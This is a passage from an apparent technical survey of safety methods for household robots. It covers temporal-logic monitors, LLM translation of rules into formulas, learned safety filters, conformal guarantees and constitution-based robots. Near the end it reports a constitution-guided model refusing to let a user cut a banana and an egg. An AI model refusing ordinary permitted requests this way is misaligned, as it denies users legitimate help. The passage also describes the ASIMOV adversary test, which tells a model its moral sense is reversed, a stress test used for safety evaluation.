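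In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model turns an owner's instruction into an STL formula, choosing from a fixed list of predicates. A program then splits the formula into steps, such as opening a drawer and picking up a bowl, and copies the rules that must always hold into every step. Ten times a second, the controller plans 1.6 seconds ahead, looking for a movement that follows the planned path and raises the score. If a safety rule's score falls too low or a deadline passes, the vision-language model gets the recent scores and makes a new plan.

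The team tested this on 49 simulated tasks with added rules, such as keeping out of a region, waiting for a set time or doing things in a given order. They compared it with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and with a version of their own system in which the language model writes a cost function instead of a formula.

| System | Finished the task | Broke a rule | Finished without breaking a rule |
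|---|---|---|---|
| With STL formulas | 88% | 20% | 80% |
| With a cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |

On the eleven tasks with timing rules, the system with formulas finished 73% without a violation, while SmolVLA and the system with a cost function finished none. The comparison with SmolVLA is uneven because the system with formulas got exact object positions from the simulator. The comparison with the cost function is fairer and suggests that the formula itself helps.

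In another test, the robot had to close a drawer that a ketchup bottle was blocking. The recorded scores showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed distance from closed, which helped the language model work out that the robot had to remove the bottle. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with this record and in 4 of 20 without it.

The controller adds the score to its other goals with a fixed weight, so it can still violate a rule if that makes the path much easier to follow. It also plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline 20 seconds away has little influence until it is close, and by then the robot may not have time to meet it.

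### Proving rules before the robot moves

Monitors check runs one at a time. An older approach, *model checking*, searches every run that a model allows. If a rule can fail, the search finds a run that breaks it.

*The Fridge Door is Open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) applied temporal logic to a household robot in a house near the University of Hertfordshire. The robot was a Care-O-bot, a wheeled service robot from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It was controlled by a list of rules, each with its own conditions and priority. One rule made the robot tell the person that the fridge door was open. The paper translated the list into a model and proved several properties about which behaviours take priority and which can interrupt others.

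Such properties are easy to get wrong by hand. Suppose a reminder to take medicine has a higher priority than the fridge warning and repeats until the person responds. If the person is asleep, the robot never mentions the fridge. Each rule is sensible on its own, and the problem appears only when they are combined.

A second study, by Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), shows how much such a proof depends on the model of the person. They proved four requirements for the robot's planner, then made the model of the person more realistic three times, checking the requirements again each time. The model began with a fixed log of a person's activities in the house, then allowed the same activities in any order, and finally let activities overlap. The model is nondeterministic, like the one that allows a child to move in any direction, but it describes what people do over a day instead of how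 fast they walk.

These proofs cover the robot's decisions but not its grip or movements. They were possible because those decisions came from a readable list. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such list to translate, so recent work mostly monitors the robot's runs instead.

### Formulas that permit the wrong order

Writing the formula is a source of error too. Suppose a robot has muddy wheels and must go to the kitchen, where it can clean them, and then to the office, which has a pale carpet. An obvious formula is

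eventually ( In(robot, kitchen) and eventually In(robot, office) )

A robot that drives through the office, then visits the kitchen, then returns to the office satisfies this formula, and the carpet is ruined. The formula requires a visit to the office after the kitchen, but it doesn't forbid an earlier one. The missing part is

( not In(robot, office) ) until In(robot, kitchen)

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi et al., 2021) lists the two versions as separate patterns in a catalogue of reusable formulas, so that engineers can choose between them deliberately. Most owners would not notice the difference, and many could not write either formula. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to translate everyday language into formulas.

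### Language models as translators

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used GPT-4 for this. Given the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", the system replaces the objects with letters, translates the pattern and puts the objects back. The result is

( not Grabbed(pie) ) until In(fish, fridge)

With the strict "until", this formula also requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge at some point, which isn't part of the sentence's meaning. The paper's longer examples use the weaker "until" for similar sentences.

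The system combines all the formulas into one automaton. Before each action, it checks whether the action would lead to a violation. If so, it blocks the action and explains why to the language model that plans the robot's actions, so that the model can choose a different one. It can prevent violations because the effect of an action such as "grab the pie" is known in advance, whereas a grip monitor cannot detect a slip before it happens.

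Yang and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, with up to five rules per task. The table shows the share of runs that broke no rule.

| Method | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Formulas translated by GPT-4 | 84% | 94% |
| Formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores follow from the design, because the system blocks every forbidden action if the formula is right and the simulator correctly reports which predicates are true. The middle row therefore measures the damage done by bad translations. Bad translations also made the robot less useful, since a wrong formula can forbid a step that the task needs. In the tests with rooms, the robot completed 76% of tasks with unchecked formulas and 98% with checked ones.

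On a physical Spot, a four-legged robot, the planner had to follow up to ten rules at once. It broke none with checked formulas, but when the rules were only in its prompt, it broke at least one in 66% of runs, including every run with more than five rules.

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models, including more recent ones, translate safety rules from English into temporal logic. They compared each model's formulas with reference formulas. Because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, they used automata to check whether any sequence of states satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none does, the two are equivalent.

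The tests also cover plans and complete runs. For plans, a program checks the model's list of subgoals against the formulas. For complete runs, the robot acts in AI2-THOR five times per task, and the program merges the runs into a tree and checks every branch.

| Model | Equivalent formulas | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Runs that were safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
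| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |

The best translators did not act the most safely. The drop from plans to runs is partly due to the change of simulator and tasks, but physical detail also matters. One plan, to pick up a wine bottle and open a cupboard, broke no rule on paper, but in the simulator the robot hit something as it opened the overhead cupboard with the bottle in its hand.

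The mistakes in translation were not where one might expect them. Rules about order were the easy ones. GPT-5 translated 99.3% of them correctly, but only 36.7% of the rules about states that must never occur. Most of the trouble came from prohibitions with a condition, such as not leaving paper near the stove while it is on:

always ( On(stove) implies not Near(paper, stove) )

Zhan and colleagues attribute the errors to wrong predicates and missing temporal structure. Leaving out "always", for example, gives a formula that covers only the first moment of the run. Writing "and" instead of "implies" gives one that requires the stove to stay on all day. The test counts any difference as an error, even one that makes the rule stricter, so not every wrong formula would be dangerous.

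Correct formulas can also conflict with the task. One prompt in the same study contains both a request for a cooking plan that ends with the oven on and a rule that an oven that is on must eventually be off. If both are read literally, no finite plan can satisfy them. A person would understand that someone turns the oven off after dinner, but the formula does not account for that later step.

Formal checks are useful as feedback even without a proof. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its plans up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when the feedback was violations found by the formal checker, and by 5.2 points when it was comments from a language model acting as judge. That judge had missed or misidentified nearly 83% of the unsafe runs.

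A translated rule can also be given directly to the robot's policy, with no monitor to enforce it. Peng and colleagues trained policies with no safety rule, with the rule in plain words, or with the rule as a formula. Compared with having no rule, π0.5 did 12.5 percentage points better on the jar tasks with the rule in words and 8.2 points better with the formula. On tasks with stacked dishes, it did 7 to 8 points worse with either. A rule in the prompt is only an input to the network, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey.

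### What the monitor can see

These systems get their predicates largely from simulators. Huang and colleagues' monitor has the complete list of contacts, the position and speed of every object, and the exact shape of every surface. The robot's policy has none of this information, and a monitor in a home wouldn't have it either.

Zhan and colleagues tested the rule that a burning candle must stay at least half a metre from anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 runs was both safe and successful. The researchers then added a simple safety filter that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. The filter worked when a towel was in front of the robot, but it failed in most of the tasks, often because the towel was outside the camera's view. Putting out the candle would also fail the task if the owner had asked for light.

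Small errors in reading predicates cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a camera wrongly reports a loose grip in one step out of 1,000. A 30-second errand at 20 steps a second has 600 steps, so about 45% of errands would include a false alarm if the errors were independent. A monitor can wait for several bad readings in a row, as Huang and colleagues do with their grasp signal, which changes only after five steps. But five steps take a quarter of a second, and in that time a dropped mug falls 31 cm, which is more than the 27 cm fall onto tile that the mug in the packaging example could survive.

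Few tests so far have used physical robots. Torshizi and colleagues ran their system on a real arm with a depth camera and a model that labels objects. In all four kinds of test, it finished more tasks safely than the version without formulas, by up to 45 percentage points. Peng and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a real Franka arm, and the results only partly matched the simulator's.

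Rules about history are also weak because one sensing error can have a lasting effect. If the robot misjudges its distance from a child, the next reading can correct the mistake within a fraction of a second. But if it fails to detect that its hand has touched raw chicken, the automaton stays in the state for a clean hand, and no later picture of the hand will correct it. The monitor then lets the robot touch any plate, cup or spoon until the next wash. A cautious engineer would make the monitor assume contamination whenever the robot has worked near raw meat and the contact readings are unclear, although the robot would then wash its hands more often than it needs to.

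## Learned concepts inside formal rules

Outside a simulator, a monitor for raw chicken has to recognise raw chicken in a camera image. Rules about what is fragile, spilled, too close or about to topple have the same problem. Nobody has defined these terms in quantities that a camera can measure, so roboticists use what Dalrymple and colleagues call level 4 specifications, in which the rule and its enforcement stay mathematical and a trained model decides when the term applies. If a network decides whether Spilled(glass) is true, Spilled is a *learned predicate*.

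Some designs use the trained model once, before the robot moves, to list the dangers in a room. Others also use it to predict what each movement will do.

### Water above a laptop

An ordinary collision filter treats a cup of water and a dry sponge alike, since either can pass over a laptop without touching it. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to tell the two apart:

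1. A camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene, and software builds a three-dimensional map with a label for each object.
2. A program asks GPT-4o about the held object and one labelled object at a time, for example whether a cup of water may pass above a laptop. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer.
3. The answers form a short list. For the cup and the laptop, the list forbids the space above the laptop, asks for caution near it and restricts rotation of the cup.
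4. The program turns the list into constraints, and a safety filter applies them 45 times a second.

To express "above", the program copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. A function g equals 1 on the surface of that shape and is larger outside it, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. The filter permits only commands with dh/dt ≥ −h². Where the list specifies caution, the limit becomes −h²/4, so the hand can approach the boundary at only a quarter of the usual rate. The filter only penalizes tilting the cup, because forbidding it could cause deadlock.

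People steered a Franka arm through 40 movements with each type of filter, five per combination of scene and held object. The table shows the average share of time in violation for some of these combinations.

| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter only | With the language model's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
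| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations of the constraints that the language model had generated, so the zero counts show that the filter enforces its list, not that the list is correct. They tested the lists separately against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. The model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When it had to produce the whole list in one answer, these figures fell to 78% and 29%.

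The model errs toward forbidding too many regions, which is better than forbidding too few, because a wrongly forbidden region makes the robot slower and less convenient, while a missing one can lead to a ruined laptop. But if a kitchen needs 20 constraints and the model finds each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all 20 is only 82%.

The constraints also apply to the position of the hand, and the filter does not represent water. If the list forbids only the space above the laptop, a jerk that throws water sideways onto the keyboard breaks no rule. The map assumes a static scene too, so if somebody moved the laptop, the filter would keep protecting its old location.

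### Boundaries from camera views

A home changes while the robot works, and a list made in advance soon goes out of date. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have a mobile robot work out its constraints from camera images as it goes. Their system, CORE, uses the vision-language model Gemma 3, which reads each image and lists safe and unsafe regions in a small fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has four spatial terms, ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN, each of which the model combines with something in the picture. A wet-floor sign, for example, gives

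unsafe: AROUND(wet floor sign)

A segmentation network then finds the sign's pixels, and the program widens that area and uses depth measurements to place it on a floor map with squares 20 cm wide. Each square collects votes from successive images, and the robot may enter it only if at least half of the votes are for "safe". The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the safe area.

In simulated runs through a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, half of the goals were in places the robot should not go, such as behind a row of traffic cones. The team compared CORE with three alternatives, with 60 runs each.

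| System | Acceptable goals: correct runs | Unacceptable goals: correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles only | 100% | 0% |
| Language model writes rules before seeing the place | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Receives the correct rules | 100% | 96.6% |

On a physical Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE behaved correctly in 26 of 30 trials. One failure came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. The others came from misplaced boundaries and objects the software misidentified. The filter always enforced the boundaries on its map, both in simulation and on the robot. The errors arose earlier, when the system chose its rules or drew the map. In simulation, for example, noise in the depth measurements could add nonexistent obstacles to the map and block an acceptable route.

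The method can react too slowly. The model needs about four seconds per image, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers two metres in that time. In some simulated runs, the model recognised the hazard too late for the robot to avoid it. The method also assumes that a new image never suddenly marks the robot's own position as unsafe. This assumption fails if, for example, someone drops a jug of water at the robot's feet.

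### Reachability inside a learned world model

Both systems represent dangers as regions of space. This works poorly for spilling sweets from an open bag, because whether a hand position is safe also depends on the bag's speed and orientation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a network for the prediction as well, with the example of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles.

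A *learned world model* is a network that predicts what the robot's sensors will register after a given command. It works on a *latent state*, a long list of numbers into which another network compresses the current camera images. The team trained the model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 in which the arm moved at random, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 in which a person spilled some of its contents. They labelled the images with visible spills by hand and used the labels to train a classifier ℓ. The classifier gives a negative number when a latent state z contains a spill.

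The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. A filter has to know earlier, when the bag is still full but nothing can save it. For that the researchers use the reachability analysis described for distance rules, with the learned model in place of the equations of motion:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over commands of V(next z) )

V is negative if there is a spill now, or if every available command leads to one later. The filter allows a command if the predicted V after that command is above 0.3. Otherwise, a second trained policy takes over and steers towards the highest V.

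In a simulated task, a robot had to pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier ℓ did not react until step 28, when they were lying down. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%.

For the bag, the team deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost only a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

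Changing the bag's colour or using a black tablecloth did not affect the filter's performance. Bags of M&M's are stiffer, and the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three kinds the team tried. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the prediction network had never learned how a stiff bag moves. They state that their implementation has no formal assurances, although the theory behind it is rigorous. Even a perfect calculation of V would guarantee only that the robot avoids spills as its own model represents them.

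The latent state can also omit information that a safety constraint depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, and the filter then makes the same decision for both. For example, an opaque flask looks the same full or empty. Unless a sensor measures its weight, the filter must either treat every such flask as full or sometimes let the robot spill one.

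Adding a rule usually requires recalculating V, which is awkward in a home where the owner keeps finding more things to protect. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) therefore gives the filter its constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The tests were all in simulation.

### When the learned model is confidently wrong

Engineers often check a learned model by training several copies and measuring how much they disagree, since disagreement suggests an unfamiliar situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats such situations as failures to avoid, like spills. But copies trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, which this method can miss.

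Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie* (2026). They trained the car's world model on ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low across the zone even though every prediction there was wrong. The car hit the obstacle under each of the earlier filters they tried.

Their own filter measures the error at each step by comparing the latent state that the model predicted with the one computed from the next camera image. The recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V in that ball. When predictions are good, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the ball grew and the filter steered away in time.

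By measuring its prediction errors, a household robot could notice that a rug is slipping under its wheels or that a bag is stiffer than expected, but only after its first wrong predictions. If the first tug on a tablecloth pulls down the glasses, the robot measures the error too late.

### Predicting that something will fall

Some dangers do not come from the robot's own movements. For example, a loose shelf may fall even though the floor beneath it is still clear. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict such events and ordinary mechanics to determine the response.

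In the main example, a four-legged robot approaches a ceiling fixture that has partly come away. From recent images, the model produces a structured output that classifies the fixture as loose and predicts that it will fall freely and may come off at any time in the next eight seconds. A program then tries up to 17 possible detachment times and calculates the regions the fixture would occupy after each, including its size and a margin for prediction error. Fifty times a second, the filter checks that the robot could still brake to a halt without entering any of these regions. In one run, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came off and later walked around the debris.

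The simulated tests also included stacks knocked over by a ball and rows of falling dominoes. Over 150 episodes, the robot avoided every collision in 99.3%, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used the same braking manoeuvre but made no predictions. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the other filter ignored any object whose lowest point was still more than 55 cm above the floor and so could not react to a hanging fixture. A robot that stopped and never reached its goal also counted as safe.

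The safety argument covers only objects on a list fixed in advance, and it assumes that the robot's actions don't affect how those objects move. This assumption is reasonable for a loose ceiling fixture, but most household breakages happen because the robot pushed, pulled or dropped something.

### A network small enough to check

A verifier can analyse a very small neural network, but not a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a robot design in which verifying a small network is enough. A large model takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors, and outputs the robot's movement.

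A wheeled robot navigating indoors measures 11 distances with a laser and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. A typical rule forbids driving forward when the distances ahead are short. The verifier checks the small network for every combination of distances and every list of numbers the large model could send, so wherever the check has succeeded, the rule holds even if the large model mistakes a wall for a doorway.

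With SmolVLA as the large model, the check certified 91.2% of the possible inputs in about 45 minutes. For the rest, a runtime shield replaces unsafe choices. In simulation, the shield reduced violations from 2.7% to zero. It changed only 1.13% of the robot's steps, but success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, because a few overridden steps at a narrow gap can make an errand fail. Across 18 runs on the physical robot, collisions fell from 27.8% to zero, and success was 61.1% with or without the shield.

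The certificate itself is statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is in fact unsafe. A robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, however, and may spend much of its time in exactly that half per cent. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. If the robot visits some part of the region ten times as often as it would by chance, the bound on unsafe steps is

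0.005 × 10 × 0.912 = 4.6%

With 27 input numbers, the concentration could be far greater than ten, which would push the bound above 100% and make it useless. The measured zeros are therefore better evidence here than the theorem.

The proof also covers only distances, not objects. Eleven evenly spaced rays over a half circle are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 31 cm at one metre, wide enough for a chair leg or a toddler's arm to fit between them. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their rules must refer to simple sensor readings, so they can't express that a glass cup should not stand near the edge of a table.

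### What the guarantee becomes

A proof about any system with a learned part has a condition in front of it:

the learned part is right at every step implies the rule holds

So the strength of the guarantee depends on how often the learned part is wrong. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ for errors in a hand-written world model applies here too, with ε as the highest chance that the learned part makes a mistake at any step, given no mistake so far. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps,

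0.9999¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in under 17 minutes. If its network is right 99.99% of the time and errors are independent, the robot has only a 37% chance of getting through a tidying session of that length without an error.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Guaranteed chance of no mistake in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
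| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that if a shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The theorem requires the system to start in a safe state and always have a permitted action. It also assumes perfect perception, which home robots lack.

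Engineers often know only the average error rate at each step, not how errors at different steps are related. The product formula then doesn't apply, and the remaining option is to add up the risks, which is called a *union bound*. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) discusses this as one remedy. In the example, the union bound on the probability of at least one error is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so it provides no guarantee.

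The true risk may be much lower, because some mistakes are harmless and others occur together. A network that overlooks a glass vase against a bright window will overlook it in every image from that angle, so hundreds of missed detections form one long failure.

Looking at the same danger several times can reduce the risk of missing it. CORE's vision-language model gave wrong answers about unsafe regions in 15 of 100 test images. At that error rate, a robot with three independent chances to notice a wet floor would miss it every time with a probability of 0.15³, or about 0.3%. Ravichandran and colleagues base their guarantee on this effect, but make it more cautious because successive images are not independent. They guarantee that the robot will avoid unsafe regions on 90% of journeys, provided that their estimate of the detection rate is correct. For a home robot that runs ten errands a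 day, that would permit an average of one violation a day.

Small error rates also take many tests to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a network has an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error.

### What conformal calibration adds

A network's outputs are a poor guide to its reliability. When a network puts the chance of a spill at 2%, spills may happen far more often than that. *Conformal prediction* checks the number against past cases instead of trusting it.

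*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to spills. The researchers collect recordings in which an action did cause a spill, and note what chance of failure the model had predicted for each. Suppose there are 99 such recordings and the engineer will tolerate a 5% risk of missing a spill:

1. Sort the 99 predicted chances from lowest to highest.
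2. Take the fifth lowest as the threshold.
3. From then on, block every action whose predicted chance of failure reaches the threshold.

Suppose a new action would cause a spill. When it is ranked with the 99 old cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It passes the filter only if it is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds however bad the network is, but a bad network gets a very low threshold, so the robot refuses nearly everything.

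The guarantee is that at most 5% of actions that would cause a spill get through. It does not limit how many harmless actions the filter blocks.

Scarbro and colleagues use the same idea for perception. The calibrated network returns a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. Their case study is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. In a kitchen, the network might return "full or empty" for a mug, and the robot would carry it as if full. If the set is too large, there may be no action that is safe for every state in it, so the robot cannot act.

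All this depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the new case and the calibration cases is the same whatever their order. This assumption fails in homes in several ways.

- **Successive moments resemble each other.** *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that data from a working robot are correlated in time, and that worn hardware and drifting sensors change them further. One remedy is to treat a whole recording as a single case. Kim and colleagues do so with 1,000 recordings, scoring each by its worst prediction error.
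- **The place changes.** Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe the guarantees as collapsing once the surroundings differ from those in the calibration data. They combine a generative model with a robust version of the method that allows for a gap between generated and real data, and test it in a simulator.
- **Homes differ from one another.** The guarantee is an average over cases. A rate of 95% is compatible with a robot that never fails in 95 homes and always fails in the other five, perhaps the ones with glass tables.

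Cao and Bansal avoid the first two problems in part, with an adaptive version that adjusts the radius of the ball after every step. When an error exceeds the radius, the ball grows, and otherwise it can shrink. Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With target rates of 5% for both the adaptive rule and the calibration recordings, an adjustment rate of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the limit is

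0.05 + 0.05 + (0.95 + 0.05)/(1,000 × 0.05) = 12%

and it holds with a probability that the engineer chooses, if the new run resembles the calibration runs. That still allows 120 steps with an error larger than the filter expected. One of them may be the step on which the robot lifts the bag.

The practical gain from a conformal margin can be small. When Kim and colleagues removed the margin from their system, it avoided collisions in 148 of 150 episodes instead of 149. Nearly all of the system's success came from predicting that the fixture would fall.

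### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

The robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught round a pitcher's handle, the thought experiment from Tsai and colleagues, is a useful test of these designs because it can go wrong in four different places. Suppose 60 cm of cord lies between the lamp and the handle, and the lamp now stands 40 cm from the pitcher. The right constraint is

always ( CaughtOn(cord, pitcher) implies distance(lamp, pitcher) < 0.6 m )

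| Failure | What happens | Does the robot's own check report a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the relation | The network reports that CaughtOn is false, so the rule permits any movement | No |
| Mispredicting its effect | The robot knows that the cord is caught, but estimates 90 cm of free cord | No |
| Writing the wrong constraint | The rule only keeps the arm 10 cm from the pitcher | No |
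| Failing to enforce | The lamp moves at 0.5 m/s and the filter brakes at 1 m/s² from 55 cm, so the lamp stops at 67.5 cm | Yes |

In three of the four cases, the pitcher breaks even though every check passes. With the wrong constraint, moving the lamp away from the pitcher increases the measured clearance even as it tightens the cord. A record of zero violations is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks whether anything broke.

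The designs above would fail for different reasons. CORE's four spatial terms can't express that one thing is tied to another. Kim and colleagues' system excludes motion that the robot itself causes. A latent safety filter could in principle learn that a taut cord moves a pitcher, but only from recordings in which cords pulled things over.

Even a very simple rule can be hard to turn into the right constraint. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine squares, with the middle square forbidden. "Not in the middle square" can refer to the cube's centre or to its whole base, and a program can check it at each step or along the entire path. These readings are all faithful to the rule, but they led to very different rates of compliance. The network that located the cube also made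 mistakes. The arm kept the whole cube out of the square in 64.7% of 400 runs, and in 88.7% once the planner allowed a 4 cm margin for uncertainty.

Tsai and colleagues propose testing the lamp case in pairs, changing only the route of the cord and keeping the lamp, the pitcher and the request the same. A robot that behaves identically in both runs has missed the CaughtOn relation, even if it passes its other checks. When the cord passes behind the pitcher and the camera can't show whether it is caught, they want the robot to look from another side or ask the owner before it moves the lamp. The formula therefore counts CaughtOn as true until there is evidence against it.

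## Safety judgments left to trained models

The designs in the previous section all place a formula between the trained model and the motors. Many of the newest robots have no such formula. Some follow safety rules written in ordinary English, which a model interprets as the robot works, as in the level 2 specifications described at the start. Others run a policy that was trained to avoid harm and uses no written rules as it runs.

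A robot that relies on a trained model for safety judgments may well infer that an owner who asks for a fried egg wants the shell broken and the pan undamaged. However, the evidence for its safety has to come from tests.

### Rules drawn from hospital records

A *robot constitution* is a list of plain-language rules that a program puts at the start of a model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared 339 constitutions. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure whether the constitutions help.

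One part of the benchmark starts from real accidents. About 100 American hospitals report the injuries that their emergency departments treat, each with a short description. The researchers took the 338,265 cases from 2023 and turned them into questions:

1. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, imagines the moments before an injury, as told by the person who got hurt. In one scene, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline.
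2. It adds things the person might do next, some sensible and some not, such as "Forget to use the guard."
3. To make a question harder, a model adds a fact to the scene that should reverse the right answer.
4. The model under test says whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score, which the paper calls *alignment*, is the share of answers that match those of human raters.

Another part uses ordinary photographs of homes and offices. The team used an image generator to add something dangerous to them, such as a small child next to the robot. The right answer often depends on the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw makes sense for a demolition robot but not for a butler robot clearing the table.

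The same process produced the constitutions. For each picture, the model also wrote a rule that would have prevented the bad outcome, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program merged the rules, adding a new one only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. A model then looked for a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amended the rule, and repeated this several times. Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

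### What the constitutions changed

On the hospital questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human raters 89.7% of the time with no constitution and 94.7% with a generated constitution of six rules. The validation set has only 163 human labels, so the gain amounts to about eight answers. Using Asimov's three laws as the constitution lowered Gemini's score to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%.

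The paper's headline result is much larger, 84.3% against 58.6% across the whole benchmark, averaged over two tests. In the normal test, the model simply answers. In the adversary test, the prompt tells the model that its sense of good and bad is reversed, but that it must still obey any constitution it has. The table shows the results of both tests for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversary test |
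|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Best on average: 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Most of the reported improvement comes from the adversary test. In the normal test, which is closer to conditions in an owner's kitchen, the longest constitution reduced wrong answers from about one in six to one in eight, and two lines about a good person did slightly better. The long text is useful when the model's own judgment has failed, because the model can apply a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without a sense of right and wrong. The comparison is also uneven because, without a constitution, the model has to say whether an instruction is undesirable, which the researchers acknowledge is a vaguer question than whether it violates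 a given rule.

In live trials, Sermanet and colleagues connected a model with a constitution to a video call and showed it objects on a table. It correctly refused to let someone use a knife on a hand. It also refused to let them cut a banana, which it classified as fragile, because one of its rules protected fragile items. It refused to let them cut an egg because a rule forbade harming living things. The researchers treat the banana as a failure of common sense but the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. For the owner, both refusals have the same effect as a wrong value of allowed(x) in a formula. An engineer could find and correct that value, but with a constitution, the engineer has to reword a rule and rerun the tests to see what else has changed.

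### Recognising danger in a picture

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenes, 287 short generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a limit on what the robot can do. Five people rated each scene and video, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much, so the benchmark leaves out the cases that people find hardest.

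In one written scene, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge what would happen if the robot told the grandmother. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of scenes on average. They were worse at judging actions. The best models were right about an action's effect 74% of the time, and about the severity of the remaining risk 66% of the time. Judging actions matters more for a robot because it has to choose what to do.

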